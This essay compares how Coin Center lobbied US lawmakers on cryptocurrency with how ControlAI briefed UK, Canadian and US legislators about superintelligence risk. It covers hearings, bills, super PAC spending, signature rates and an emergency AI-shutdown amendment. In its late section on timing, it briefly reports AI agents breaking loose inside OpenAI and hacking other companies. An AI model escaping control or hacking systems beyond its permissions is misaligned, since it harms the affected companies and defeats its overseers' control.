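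Once Brito was in touch with the staff, he introduced them to others, including Gavin Andresen, Bitcoin's lead software developer, and Patrick Murck, the lawyer for the Bitcoin Foundation. The foundation was a disorganised nonprofit and the nearest thing the currency had to a trade association. Andresen and Murck were both in Washington in June 2013 for a conference that the International Centre for Missing and Exploited Children had helped organise. Brito and Murck joined a task force that grew out of the conference, and that summer the foundation briefed law enforcement officials at a meeting hosted by the Treasury's financial crime agency, FinCEN. Brito and a colleague were also finishing a primer on Bitcoin for policymakers. He thinks the outcome of a hearing is often settled in the weeks and months before it, while experts are educating the staff.

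### One senator and seven witnesses

The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee held the hearing on the afternoon of 18 November 2013. According to the transcript, *Beyond Silk Road* (2014), Carper was the only senator present. The others were still travelling back to Washington for a 5.30 vote, and Carper ended the session when the vote was due. The witnesses therefore had access to one legislator and his staff for about two and a half hours, although people around the world watched the webcast.

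| Witness | Organisation | Main points |
|---|---|---|
| Jennifer Shasky Calvery | FinCEN | Existing money-laundering rules already cover companies that exchange virtual currency |
| Mythili Raman | Justice Department | Virtual currencies are not illegal in themselves, and current criminal laws are broad enough |
| Edward Lowery | Secret Service | Major international cybercriminals mostly use currencies run by a central operator, not Bitcoin |
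| Ernie Allen | International Centre for Missing and Exploited Children | The technology has great social potential, but anonymity online protects people who exploit children |
| Patrick Murck | Bitcoin Foundation | Clear rules would help, and banks are refusing accounts to Bitcoin companies |
| Jeremy Allaire | Circle, a new payments company | Financial companies should meet a high standard, but need guidance on tax |
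| Jerry Brito | Mercatus Center | Existing law is enough, and special rules could drive legitimate companies abroad |

At first Carper spoke mostly about crime. The previous month federal agents had closed Silk Road, an online market where people bought illegal drugs with bitcoins. He mentioned child pornography, murder for hire, and a Silk Road seller suspected of sending the poison ricin to President Obama. But the hearing's title also mentioned the "promises" of virtual currencies, and he said that some companies simply wanted a chance to follow the rules.

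The officials did much to make the subject less frightening. Shasky Calvery compared the roughly $8 billion in Bitcoin transactions over the previous year with an estimated $1.6 trillion in criminal proceeds available for laundering in 2009. She said cash was probably still the best medium for laundering money. When Carper asked what new laws the agencies needed, none of the three requested one aimed at Bitcoin. Raman said the department still supported some general updates to money laundering laws, and Lowery wanted help hiring skilled investigators.

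Carper asked the second panel where they agreed and disagreed, how well FinCEN's guidance fitted their businesses, what risks consumers faced, and whether it mattered that nobody knew who had invented Bitcoin. The four agreed that regulators should apply existing law at the point where people exchange virtual currency for ordinary money. Allaire said they might differ over how much anonymity to allow. Murck admitted that Bitcoin was a high-risk environment and not quite ready for most consumers.

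No bank or consumer organisation testified, and nobody on the second panel was a sceptic. With so few experts to choose from, Carper had little chance of hearing a claim challenged. Carper had said that about $1.2 billion in transactions had passed through Silk Road. Brito said its drug sales were less than $200 million, and used that figure to argue that Liberty Reserve, a currency with a central operator, had been a far bigger problem. Carper did not ask him why the two Silk Road figures differed.

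### How much the briefings changed

Murck told BreakerMag that "one hundred percent" of the hearing's good result was due to his and others' outreach. The dates make this hard to believe. The Justice Department had brought its first case against a digital currency business in 2007. FinCEN had broadened its rules to cover new payment systems in 2011 and explained how they applied to virtual currencies in March 2013, before the conference where Murck met the agency's staff. Officials who thought they already had enough power had little reason to ask Congress for a ban.

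The outreach better explains Allen's testimony. He ran an organisation that fights child abuse, and could have been Bitcoin's most damaging critic. At the June conference, a federal prosecutor had compared Bitcoin to child pornography, and Murck had angrily objected. Murck and Allen talked at length there and kept talking for months. Allen then told Carper he was enthusiastic about virtual currencies, though he also asked Congress to deal with anonymity online, which few Bitcoin supporters would have welcomed.

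The Senate Banking Committee held a hearing the next day. Brito says the committee hurried to schedule it after learning of Carper's, so that it could claim jurisdiction too. Senator Chuck Schumer, who in 2011 had called Bitcoin a form of money laundering, now said he did not want to stamp it out. He also said people had misunderstood his earlier remarks, so it isn't clear that anyone had changed his mind.

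### Coin Center's early years

Brito founded Coin Center in September 2014 as a nonprofit specialising in cryptocurrency policy, with $1 million from the industry. In 2018 it had six staff, who worked around a single table in a shared office. By May 2025 its website listed four staff and an outside counsel, and the group described its purpose as defending people's right to write and publish code and to use open cryptocurrency networks privately.

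When a reporter referred to Coin Center's lobbying for the industry, Brito replied that the group's allegiance was to the technology. But its money and board come largely from people with a stake in cryptocurrency. In May 2018 the chief executive of Kraken, an exchange, gave $1 million and offered to match other donations up to another $1 million. By the end of the month Coin Center had received $3.2 million.

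It also hired Sternhell Group, a lobbying firm whose clients included Citigroup. BreakerMag found in federal disclosure filings that the organization had paid the firm $740,000 since late 2014, or a little under $200,000 a year. That is modest for Washington but far more than most volunteer campaigns could afford. Some of the access that seems to come from expertise may therefore come from having a connected lobbyist.

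Expertise was still scarce. Just over a year after he first met Brito, Collins left the Senate to run government outreach at Coinbase, the largest American exchange. He found that in an hour with a politician or regulator, he might spend 45 minutes explaining the technology and have only five left to discuss what he wanted. Offices that already understood Bitcoin would have saved him most of that time, but they would also have had less need to meet with him.

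According to BreakerMag, someone from Coin Center testified at every congressional hearing on cryptocurrency until July 2018, counting Brito's 2013 appearance. One day in June 2017, Brito and Peter Van Valkenburgh, the group's research director, testified to two House committees at the same time. The group spent two years talking to Mick Mulvaney, a Republican, and Jared Polis, a Democrat, before the two members formed the Congressional Blockchain Caucus in 2016.

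Coin Center's clearest early influence on a bill was in California. In February 2015 Matt Dababneh, who chaired the State Assembly's finance committee, introduced a bill closely based on a draft of New York's strict licensing rules, which had led some companies to leave that state. Coin Center's staff say they learned that he wanted to attract technology companies. They worked with him on a new version that exempted businesses that never hold customers' money and gave start-ups a provisional licence. The Assembly passed it, but the State Senate did not.

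This is close to legislative subsidy, since Dababneh already had an aim and Coin Center knew enough to write a bill that suited it. It was also a success, though no law resulted. Brito said that many of the group's wins were "simply that bad stuff doesn't happen". He may well be right, but such influence is very hard to check, because most bad bills fail without anyone's help.

### Nine days in August 2021

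Coin Center faced its hardest test in the summer of 2021, over a bill that had little to do with cryptocurrency. The Senate was close to passing President Biden's infrastructure bill, worth about a trillion dollars, and the bill's sponsors wanted revenue to offset part of the cost. The text they published on 1 August extended tax reporting to cryptocurrency "brokers". Stockbrokers already report their customers' sales to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The new clause covered anyone paid to provide a regular service "effectuating transfers of digital assets" for someone else. Congress's tax estimators expected the cryptocurrency provisions to raise about $28 billion over ten years.

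An exchange like Coinbase knows who its customers are and could file these reports. But the definition might also cover people who never learn their users' names, such as validators, who check transactions and add them to the shared record, and developers of digital wallet software.

On 4 August, three days after the text appeared, Senators Ron Wyden, Cynthia Lummis and Pat Toomey proposed an amendment to exempt validators, wallet makers and software developers. Wyden chaired the Finance Committee, which handles tax law, so few senators could have been more useful to Coin Center and its allies. Coinbase and the Blockchain Association, a trade group that several large crypto companies had launched in 2018, also backed the amendment.

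The next day Senators Mark Warner and Rob Portman offered a narrower amendment, which the White House preferred. It exempted validators on networks like Bitcoin, which rely on computing power, but not those on networks where validators pledge their own coins as security. Cryptocurrency supporters objected that Congress would be favouring one kind of technology over another.

Senators from both camps announced a compromise on 9 August that would have exempted wallet sellers and both kinds of validators. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen welcomed it. By then the Senate had already voted to limit debate, so the sponsors needed the consent of every senator to change the bill. Richard Shelby of Alabama asked to add $50 billion for military projects as well. Bernie Sanders objected, and Shelby then objected to the compromise.

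The Senate passed the bill the next day, 69 to 30, with the original clause. The House approved it unchanged in November, and Biden signed it.

The campaigners got access within days and persuaded senators of both parties to negotiate over a few lines in a 2,700-page bill. They lost because of an unrelated dispute about military spending. Any one of 100 senators could block the change, and Shelby cared more about the military money than about anything Coin Center or its allies could offer him. Those allies included the exchanges and the trade association, which could not prevent the failure either, so Coin Center's size does not explain it.

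### What became of the clause

In Axios' *Exit interview with Coin Center chief*, Brito said the industry held up the bill, lost, and then "we filed suit". The lawsuit, which Coin Center brought against the Treasury in June 2022, challenged the law's requirement that businesses receiving more than $10,000 in digital assets report who sent them, rather than its definition of a broker. Coin Center argued that the requirement violated the constitutional rights to privacy and free association. A federal judge in Kentucky dismissed the case in 2023, and an appeals court revived part of it the following year.

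The fight over brokers moved to the Treasury, which told senators in February 2022 that it did not intend to cover people such as validators and wallet sellers, who have no useful information for the IRS. In 2024 it issued a final rule for exchanges and others that hold customers' assets, requiring them to report on sales made from 2025.

A second rule, issued in the last days of 2024, covered some operators of websites where users trade directly with each other. The Blockchain Association and other groups sued almost immediately. Congress then overturned the rule through a procedure that lets simple majorities cancel recent regulations. The House voted 292 to 132, and President Trump signed the measure in April 2025.

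Most of what Wyden, Lummis and Toomey had wanted therefore happened within four years, though the legal definition survived. The 2021 campaign does not deserve all the credit, because Republicans had since won control of the White House and both houses of Congress, and the industry had just spent heavily on the election.

### Fairshake and the arrival of large money

For years, political donations gained crypto supporters very little. In 2014 a lawyer named Dan Backer set up a political action committee and sent ten members of Congress $250 each in bitcoins. Only one reported receiving the gift, two returned it, and most never claimed theirs. In 2018 Brian Forde, a former White House technology adviser, raised about $300,000 in cryptocurrency for his House race in California. He came fourth in the primary with 6 percent of the vote, after a rival's advertisement linked his donors to drug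 deals and human trafficking.

Lobbying also started small. Coinbase spent $80,000 on lobbying in 2017, according to BreakerMag, but reported more than $3 million in 2022. The next year several companies began funding Fairshake, a super PAC, which is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The largest donors were Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Fairshake has two sister committees, one supporting Republicans and the other Democrats. Most of their advertisements have not mentioned cryptocurrency, perhaps because their strategists had learned from races like Forde's.

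The cryptocurrency industry spent $133 million on congressional races in 2024, according to *The Big Crypto Whiff* (Davis-Diver, 2026), an article in the left-leaning *American Prospect*. Tens of millions went to defeating Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, and other legislators could see that the industry might spend against them too.

Published totals for 2026 differ. Davis-Diver reported $206 million by mid-September. Just after the election, *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* (Lang and Price, 2026) put the figure at roughly $200 million, while *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported just over $170 million from a fund of about $260 million. The September total is probably higher because it includes company donations that the committees had not yet spent. Super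 PACs have to report donations and spending separately to the Federal Election Commission. Grigera Naón's figure comes from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker based on these filings, and is the better guide to what the committees spent.

The results were poor. Brown ran again in Ohio and beat the opponent whom crypto committees had supported with $40 million. Molly White, who runs the tracker, counted crypto and AI super PACs together in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) and found that their side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), White adds that their candidates would have won most of the super PACs' successful races anyway.

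### Contributions and votes

Even when the industry lost an election, its spending may have led legislators to change their votes to avoid becoming a target. In 2024 most House Democrats opposed bills that the industry wanted. The following year 102 House Democrats voted for the GENIUS Act, which set rules for stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep a constant value, usually one dollar. Trump signed it in July 2025.

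Ferguson, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Break Everything*, examined how House Democrats voted on the GENIUS Act and on the Clarity Act, a broader bill to regulate crypto markets. They found the published totals of political donations too unreliable for research and built their own, counting only donors with clear ties to cryptocurrency. Each extra $1,000 from these donors was associated with a 0.2 percent increase in the odds that a member would vote for the GENIUS Act. Conservative Democrats were more likely to vote for it, as were members whose districts had more high-income households or more Hispanic residents. The presidential vote in the district and the member's own margin of victory made no difference.

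An increase in the odds is not the same as an equal increase in the probability. Here is what the estimate implies if it applies equally to every dollar:

| Extra contributions | Member who started at 25% likely to vote yes | Member who started at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 25.4% | 50.5% |
| $100,000 | 28.9% | 55.0% |
| $500,000 | 47.5% | 73.1% |

A typical donation would therefore matter little, but a very large one could matter a good deal. However, the study can't show whether the money or the support came first, and controlling for ideology removes only part of this problem. An earlier study by members of the same team had less of this problem because it followed Democrats who had voted for the 2010 financial reforms and later voted to weaken them. The new study also leaves out the Senate, which has too few members for this kind of analysis. Ferguson is an adviser to Better Markets,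 an organisation that supports stricter financial regulation, and the paper is openly hostile to the industry.

The crypto industry's money was not enough to advance the Clarity Act in the Senate. On 15 September 2026 a vote to move the bill forward failed 49 to 50, short of the 60 votes it needed, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). All the Democrats voted against it, even those friendliest to the industry. Law360's *Dems Block Crypto Bill Over Ethics Concerns* reports that they thought its ethics rules were too weak. President Trump and his family have crypto businesses. Three Republicans worried about the effect on lending by community banks, and a fourth changed his vote for procedural reasons.

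### What the early group kept

Coin Center is about as small as it was at the start, but it is no longer the obvious organisation to call. A congressional office that wants to understand a clause can ask the Blockchain Association, a company's own lobbyists or a staffer who has worked on the subject for years. Banks have also become organised opponents. Ferguson and colleagues say that banking groups mostly let the GENIUS Act pass because it seemed to ban interest on stablecoins, but companies soon found ways to offer returns through affiliates. The dispute over who may pay interest is mainly between banks and crypto firms, and a nonprofit that defends the right to publish code has little to contribute.

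The early experts' idea of what to regulate has lasted better than their privileged position. In 2013 they argued that government should regulate the companies that exchange cryptocurrency and leave the underlying network alone. Brito was still making this argument when he left Coin Center at the end of 2024, comparing it to how the US regulates businesses on the internet but not the internet itself. The tax rules now largely take this approach, since exchanges have to report and most software developers do not. But FinCEN was already regulating the exchanges before the first hearing, so the experts may have defended the approach more than created it.

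They had less control over which party took up their cause. In 2018 Brito was satisfied that Coin Center had kept cryptocurrency from becoming a partisan issue. The next year Facebook announced Libra, a plan for a global digital currency, and many lawmakers, mostly Democrats, became suspicious of the whole technology. Brito told Axios that there was "a progressive case for crypto", and that one of his biggest regrets was not presenting it to lawmakers on the left before events like the Libra announcement hardened their opinions.

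An earlier effort would probably not have been enough. The 2013 witnesses had talked about people without bank accounts, and Brito had complained that it cost 5 percent to send his mother's money to Spain. After 2019, Democrats had other reasons for distrust, including the collapse of the exchange FTX in 2022 and later the Trump family's businesses. But their opinions were not fixed, since 102 of them voted for the stablecoin law. Ferguson and colleagues think the promise of cheaper payments to families abroad may explain why members with many Hispanic constituents were more supportive. The progressive case seems to have persuaded some Democrats, but only after the industry had the money to repeat it.

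The small group and the large companies want different things on privacy. At the first hearing Allaire said that Circle would verify its customers' identities thoroughly, and a company that does this can accept rules that would make private payments impossible. Coin Center defends people who want to pay without leaving a permanent record, as they can with cash. In late 2020 it opposed a Treasury proposal to make financial companies collect more information about transfers to private wallets, and the department never put it into effect. Ferguson and colleagues think the argument about keeping payment data from the government is specious, and they say they now hear it less and less.

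Coin Center still relies on the wider industry to win votes in Congress. The version of the Clarity Act that the House passed in 2025 included a protection that the group had sought for years, under which developers who never control customers' money would not count as money transmitters. No comparable lobby exists for developers alone, so the protection had its best chance in a bill that large companies wanted. That bill will expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first (Daodu, 2026, *Does the CLARITY Act Die on January 3?*). If it expires, Coin Center will have to ask for the protection again in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both houses.

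## AI: one small group's record of briefing lawmakers

ControlAI wants governments to stop AI companies from building superintelligence, so unlike Coin Center, it cannot rely on an industry that shares most of its goals. It has published detailed accounts of how it gets meetings. Its staff and supporters wrote most of them, but parliamentary records and press reports can confirm some of the results.

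### From a cold email to a debate

lgonza describes ControlAI's method as a funnel with five stages: outreach, briefing, signature, public statement and parliamentary action. According to García Martínez, the team first looked for parliamentarians with an interest in AI, which was slow. It then emailed others without any introduction, and more of them agreed to meet than García Martínez had expected. The team kept writing to people who did not answer, and tried to end each meeting by asking which colleagues might be interested.

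A briefing takes about 45 minutes, and usually two of ControlAI's staff attend. García Martínez found that at least four in five parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using a chatbot for simple tasks. If an adviser from an unknown campaign group says that AI could cause human extinction, a parliamentarian will ask how, and has no particular reason to believe the answer. The advisers therefore show a 2023 statement that calls reducing this risk a global priority. They let the parliamentarian read the names of its signatories, who include Nobel laureates and the heads of leading AI companies, before explaining the reasons for concern. Wiener's invented group gained nothing by offering state legislators its own expert information, whereas ControlAI relies on the reputations of people legislators can look up.

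The advisers also bring newspaper articles, which parliamentarians often ask to keep, and a YouGov poll in which 79 percent of respondents supported creating a UK regulator for AI.

The advisers then ask the lawmaker to sign a statement. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recalls that the staffers and MPs who first saw the statement all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". ControlAI kept the word, but the statement asks only for the binding regulation that the government had already promised, which makes it easier for a Labour MP to sign. ControlAI waited to argue for banning superintelligence until parliamentarians understood the subject better.

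One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask what they could do about the problem. García Martínez now mentions possible next steps earlier in meetings.

### The UK figures to May 2026

By 5 May 2026, lgonza had counted 125 parliamentarians, including about as many MPs as peers. The team had held more than 160 meetings, including one with the Prime Minister's office. About 48.5 percent of the politicians who did not already support the cause signed after a meeting.

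About three staff did this work over 16 months, a total of about 48 staff-months, and each gained an average of about 2.6 signatures a month. The team held only about ten meetings a month, which suggests that getting meetings was harder than finding time for them. García Martínez had led more than 150 meetings by February 2026, so the UK record depends heavily on one person.

The rate also depends on the start date. lgonza counts from December 2024, but García Martínez writes that briefings began in September 2024 and, elsewhere in the same post, that the team began briefing systematically in November. Counting from September reduces the rate to about 2.1 signatures per person per month, and counting from November gives 2.3.

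Not all the signatures came from the briefings. If each of the 160 meetings had been with one unconvinced politician, about 78 would have signed afterwards. That would leave about 47 who signed by email or before their meeting started. lgonza credits emails from constituents with only five to ten signatures. Other signatories may have heard about the campaign from colleagues.

ControlAI has not said how many parliamentarians turned it down or never replied. According to a summary by Andrea (2026), who testified for the group in Canada, it began with cold outreach to all UK lawmakers. The two Houses and the devolved legislatures together have about 1,700 members, so fewer than one in ten had agreed to a meeting by May 2026. The half of these who signed therefore came from a small and fairly willing minority.

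### Slow, steady, then faster

García Martínez describes three phases in the growth of support. The first few supporters were the hardest to get, because nobody else had signed and taking a position seemed risky. From about 10 supporters to 40 or 50, the number grew steadily as the team delivered more briefings. After that, supporters introduced colleagues, more constituents wrote in, and each signature took less effort.

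The published totals partly support this. García Martínez reported in May 2025 that a third of the roughly 70 parliamentarians briefed had signed, which implies about 24 signatures. The other totals come from García Martínez and lgonza.

| Date | Supporters | Average gain per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 0 | |
| Mid-May 2025 | about 24 | 4 |
| December 2025 | just over 100 | 11 |
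| 5 May 2026 | 125 | 5 |

Signatures came in faster during 2025, but then the pace slowed. García Martínez wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster", which may be true of speeches and questions in Parliament but wasn't true of signatures. At the end of July, Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, still gave the total as "more than 125". The people easiest to persuade may have already signed, or the staff may have moved on to preparing debates and amendments. The May 2025 estimate is probably too low because it leaves out anyone who signed without a meeting, but even if there were 40 signatures by then, the second half of 2025 would still be the fastest period.

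The share of people who signed after a meeting also rose. If one in three of the first 70 signed and 48.5 percent of all 160 did, about 60 percent of the last 90 must have signed. Existing signatures may have attracted more, or colleagues may have been introducing people who were likely to agree.

### One employee in Canada

ControlAI has since used the same method in other countries. Its work in Canada is a useful test of the method because a different person did the briefings. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, Ishual (2026), the group's only employee there, reports briefing more than 135 legislators, almost a third of the Canadian Parliament, between July 2025 and late November 2026. More than 40 publicly support ControlAI's Canadian statement, or about 2.4 signatures a month, which is close to the UK rate per person. Roughly 30 percent of those briefed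 have signed, a smaller share than in the UK, but the statement became public only in June.

The method therefore doesn't seem to depend on García Martínez, but it may depend on other advantages. Ishual had been a senior safety scientist in the research group of Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most famous AI scientists, and few small groups can send someone with that background to a first meeting.

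Andrea says that ControlAI's work led to a series of Canadian parliamentary hearings on AI risk. Two of its staff testified, as did Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which also warn about advanced AI. Testifying is a valuable form of access, and like-minded witnesses filled several of the seats. But a committee could well have studied AI in 2026 without any prompting.

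In the United States, ControlAI now reports more than 100 briefings for "members of Congress and staff" and more than 195,000 messages from citizens to elected officials. Going by lgonza's spring figures, most of those briefings were for staff.

### What the Lords debates confirm

Peers debated superintelligence twice in January 2026. Andrea credits ControlAI with leading to both debates, but the official record differs slightly. According to Hansard (2026), Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened the first debate, on 8 January, by thanking ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech. He asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in the UK and promote an international ban. He also said that a book had given him a lifelong interest in the subject, and that he had first spoken about it in the Lords in his twenties. ControlAI helped an existing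 ally do more, as the theory of legislative subsidy would predict.

Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened the second debate, on 29 January, by asking about an international moratorium. Hansard (2026) records that he and Baroness Foster both thanked ControlAI. Ten peers spoke before the minister, and about half wanted a moratorium or something like it. Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. Lord Markham worried that a one-sided moratorium would let North Korea or a terrorist group develop the technology first. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium was highly desirable but impossible in the short term, since the United States under President Trump would not cooperate. The minister said she could not speculate about legislation.

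The peers' wording is better evidence of influence than their thanks. In May 2025 García Martínez had published a list of memorable arguments for briefings, including that AI is "grown, not built" and that the head of the AI company Anthropic had admitted people understand perhaps 3 percent of how AI systems work. Foster made the first point in the first debate and Lord Goldsmith the second, and Lord Clement-Jones made both in the second debate. The peers could have found these public lines elsewhere, but two speakers in the second debate had thanked the group and Clement-Jones described its campaign. As with the Rutherford Institute's model resolution on drones, shared wording is better evidence of influence on the text than on the decision to speak.

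Other peers used the debates to raise their own concerns. In the first debate, Baroness Kidron spoke about Britain's dependence on American technology companies, and Baroness Browning quoted a briefing from the Institution of Engineering and Technology. ControlAI could help get superintelligence debated but had little control over what peers said.

### An amendment that nobody voted on

In March 2026 Alex Sobel, the MP who later introduced ControlAI's bill, tabled an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to lgonza, Sobel drafted it with ControlAI's input. The amendment, New Clause 12, would have let the Secretary of State order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as one likely to cause large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or severe harm to human life. It would also have required a report on the possible causes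 of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. Eleven Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs co-sponsored the amendment.

lgonza calls this the first time that Parliament had considered binding powers designed for catastrophic AI risk. That is too generous, because tabling an amendment only puts it on a list. UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) still recorded on 3 June that the House had not considered NC12. Computer Weekly reported that the government had not endorsed the proposal.

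The Commons finished with the bill on 16 June. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists the three amendments that MPs voted on, and NC12 is not among them. The government defeated all three by large margins, so NC12 would very probably have lost a vote too.

The amendment did get press coverage and gave 11 MPs something specific to support. Kidron and Clement-Jones then tabled a much smaller change in the Lords. According to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, the change was meant to find out whether the bill's definition of a digital service covers AI models and agents.

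### A bill, a letter and a debate in the Commons

ControlAI's requests became more ambitious in the autumn. Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbench MP a short slot to argue for a new law. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that they included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

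The letter shows how many parliamentarians would accept a harder request, since it calls for a ban and the campaign statement calls for regulation. By May, 93 members at Westminster had signed the statement. If everyone who signed the letter was among them, about three quarters of the 93 were willing to go further. Some may not have signed the statement, in which case the share is lower.

A supporter's priorities can also differ from the group's. Baroness Berger, a former Labour MP, was leading the campaign in the Lords by July. She told Ahmed that success would include serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities, as well as guardrails and official recognition of superintelligence as a threat. ControlAI campaigns for that recognition, but its statement does not include a call for investment in British AI.

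On 19 November the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake was due to open a debate on regulating advanced AI. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, calls it the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. But Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, had announced a debate on the same subject, also with Lake, for the evening of 26 October. Either the October debate did not go ahead as planned or the November one was not the first. According to Hansard (2025), MPs had also debated AI safety in December 2025 in Westminster Hall, a smaller debating room.

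Government policy has moved much less than Parliament's attention. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported in October that ministers were struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. The group had made its case to more than 100 parliamentarians, but that had not settled the question within government. Ministers also hear from AI companies much more often than from campaigners.

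### The comparison with eight other campaigns

lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that its recruitment of parliamentarians was at or near the top for speed. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded. ControlAI also commented on their draft. They disclose all this, invite criticism, and recommend that donors give the group more money.

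Some of the comparisons are not very informative. Greenpeace's Climate Vote collected pledges from voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign collected signatures from 1,152 local councillors. The figure for Results UK is the total membership of several all-party groups it has supported over 40 years. Joining such a group takes less commitment than signing a statement, and dividing the total by 40 years does not show how fast Results UK could recruit.

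Comparing three campaigns that asked MPs for public support is a better test. lgonza's total for ControlAI includes peers and members of devolved legislatures, so the table below counts only MPs. The rates are based on lgonza's figures and an estimate that half of ControlAI's 93 Westminster supporters are MPs.

| Campaign | MPs who signed | Months | Staff working on Parliament | MPs per month | MPs per staff member per month |
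|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | about 46 | 16 | about 3 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Zero Hour | 192 | about 66 | 1 to 2 | 2.9 | 1.5 to 2.9 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | about 12 | 3 to 5 | 7.3 | 1.5 to 2.4 |
| The Big Ask | 412 | 42 | 10 to 20 | 9.8 | 0.5 to 1.0 |

On this measure ControlAI is no faster than Zero Hour and much slower than the People's Pledge. Its strong overall result comes from the Lords and the devolved legislatures. Peers never face re-election, which may make it easier for them to sign a statement about extinction.

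The other campaigns also had advantages that ControlAI lacked. Before the People's Pledge began, a YouGov poll found that 61 percent of the public supported an EU referendum, and Boris Johnson signed the pledge within ten days of its launch. Zero Hour started after Parliament had declared a climate emergency. When ControlAI began, according to lgonza, only one serving legislator worldwide, the US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement about extinction from AI. Getting 46 MPs to sign one without a public campaign is impressive, even if the pace was ordinary.

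How much each campaign asked of MPs is harder to compare. The 412 MPs who backed The Big Ask signed an early day motion, which commits them to very little. lgonza rates both ControlAI's and Zero Hour's requests as high-commitment, but Zero Hour asked MPs to back a particular bill.

The campaigns used for comparison were also, in lgonza's words, "well known and relatively successful". Comparing ControlAI with them is a demanding test of its speed, but cannot show how often campaigns like it fail. The comparison also includes no other AI group. A group that had approached the same Parliament in the same months with a different method would help separate the effect of ControlAI's briefings from the effect of AI as a subject.

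### Two other AI groups

The nearest American counterpart is the Center for AI Policy, a small group founded in 2023 to press Congress for binding rules on advanced AI. It drafted a model bill and took it to congressional offices, but closed in 2025 when its funding ran out. Its director wrote on the forum LessWrong under the name Mass_Driver, and García Martínez quotes one of the posts. In December 2024 at least five offices, some of them belonging to Judiciary Committee members, were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. In April 2025 the director of a district office asked for material explaining what a data centre was.

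These offices knew very little and agreed to meetings, as parliamentarians in London did, so the group did not close for lack of access. ethanelasky (2026) argues in *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* that campaigners need an ambitious text ready for Congress after a serious AI accident, and names the defunct group's draft bill as one candidate, alongside ControlAI's draft and a treaty from MIRI. In Kingdon's terms, the group had its proposal ready before a window opened, but it ran out of money before anyone took the proposal up.

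Encode, which began as a youth organisation, worked at the state level in California, where outside organisations can formally sponsor a bill. Sponsors usually help to write the bill and find votes for it. With a handful of staff, Encode co-sponsored a 2024 bill on the safety of large AI models, which the governor vetoed. It then co-sponsored a milder bill that became law in September 2025 and requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

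Encode helped to pass a law, which neither ControlAI nor the Center for AI Policy has done. But it had several allies, and the same state senator introduced both bills. The second bill drew on a report by an expert group that the governor set up after vetoing the first, and it passed partly because it asked for less. Encode's record fits Cairney's view that small groups do better in smaller jurisdictions.

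### The method or the moment

ControlAI briefed legislators while AI was becoming much more prominent, so some of its supporters might have spoken up anyway. García Martínez acknowledges this, and mentions sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development as outside causes.

The dates help to separate the two explanations. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) lists the year's main incidents: by March Anthropic had a model that could hack at the level of a nation state, in May AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI, and in July they hacked other companies. By then ControlAI already had almost all of its 125 signatures, about 100 of them from 2025, so the most alarming events of 2026 cannot explain those. Signatures also came in more slowly in early 2026, even as the news about AI got worse.

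Other people were also warning legislators in 2025. Foster told the Lords about a recent statement by 800 prominent figures calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, and Clement-Jones had joined a separate international call for limits on AI. A peer who was convinced by these warnings might have signed ControlAI's statement because it was the one they received in the post.

Events probably played a larger part in the bill, the letter and Lake's debate, which all came after the July incidents. Lake's case for the debate relied on AI systems that had hacked companies and breached government systems, and on a warning from an engineer who had left Anthropic. Ahmed reported in July that members of both parties in Congress had introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, and *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described bills in both countries in September. ControlAI had little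 more than one full-time employee briefing Congress in the spring, so it is unlikely to be the main reason for the American bills. In the UK, however, it already had a draft bill, a willing MP and a list of sympathetic members when the news broke. Without them, the alarm might have led to a few speeches but no bill.

ControlAI could test its method much better in Germany, where it had one employee in early 2026. One person cannot approach every member of the Bundestag at once, so ControlAI could choose at random whom to contact first. After six months, it could compare what the contacted members and the rest had said in public about superintelligence. Both groups would have seen the same news, so any large difference would probably be due to the briefings.

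## Which accounts of AI risk reach lawmakers first

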